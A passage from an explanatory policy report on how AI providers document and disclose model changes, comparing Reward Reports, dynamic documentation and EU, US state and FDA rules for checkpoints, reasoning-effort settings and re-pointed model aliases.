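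The report raises questions that a description of the model alone would leave out, such as how often Meta will retrain it, what kind of output would make Meta take it offline, and who can veto its public operation. A customer could use the answers to judge how long an evaluation is likely to remain valid.

Mehta and colleagues, who include Gilbert, think Reward Reports don't go far enough because they don't track performance on key measures over time. They want dynamic documentation, which would combine the written record with regular test results and sorted user feedback. For the tests, they suggest standard measures like those in HELM, the public benchmark. HELM's toxicity scores later proved unreliable over time because the scoring service had changed, so a dynamic record would also need a control set.

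They also draw a warning from environmental impact statements, which US agencies have had to write for major projects since 1970. These statements often justified a project's effects instead of holding anyone responsible for them. But agencies had to respond to every public comment, which opened their decisions to outsiders. One project in 2020 received about 59,000 comments. An AI provider with hundreds of millions of users could not answer each complaint, but it could publish how many complaints of each kind it received and what it did about them.

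### Three changes under each regime

The table applies these rules to a checkpoint released every five hours, a lower default reasoning effort, and an alias that the provider points to a new model. The assumptions differ by row. In the high-risk row, the model is part of a hiring tool and the 2027 rules already apply. In the next two rows, the provider is large enough to be covered, and its model poses systemic risk in the EU and exceeds the computation threshold in the two states. In the FDA row, the model is part of a medical device.

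The alias is the hardest case for a customer. The provider may have met its legal duties by testing and documenting the new model thoroughly, without telling customers the date their requests began to reach it. Only the triggers and the Reward Report come close to requiring that date, and neither is law.

| Regime | Five-hourly checkpoint | Lower default effort | Re-pointed alias |
|---|---|---|---|
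| Abraham and Bucknall's triggers (proposal) | No duty unless it crosses the capability or drift limit. **Unclear:** which earlier version to compare with | Log and disclose; full evaluation if it crosses the capability limit | Full evaluation if abilities or refusals differ enough. **Unclear:** whether moving an alias counts as a routing change |
| EU, high-risk system | No new assessment if the first one planned for it. **Unclear:** whether staged retraining counts as continuing to learn | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected. **Unclear:** how large a loss of accuracy is enough | Same test. **Unclear:** whether the first assessment can cover a future model that nobody has seen |
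| EU, general-purpose model under the Code | Keep documents current; update the risk report first if its reasoning no longer holds. **Unclear:** when small steps add up | Probably no new risk report, unless less reasoning weakens refusals | Documents and risk report for the new model. **Unclear:** whether customers must learn the date of the switch |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | New report only if the version is "substantially modified". **Unclear:** the law leaves the standard to developers | Probably none. **Unclear:** whether changing a setting modifies a model | Report when the new model is first deployed, which may be before the alias moves |
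| FDA change control plan | No new submission if the plan covers the retraining and the version passes its tests | Same, if the plan lists this change; otherwise the maker must assess whether it needs a new submission | Difficult to plan for if the maker does not know what the next model will be |
| Reward Report (voluntary) | Describe the training loop, its rewards and the review dates | Changelog entry with the reason | Changelog entry. **Unclear:** whether a new model needs a new report |
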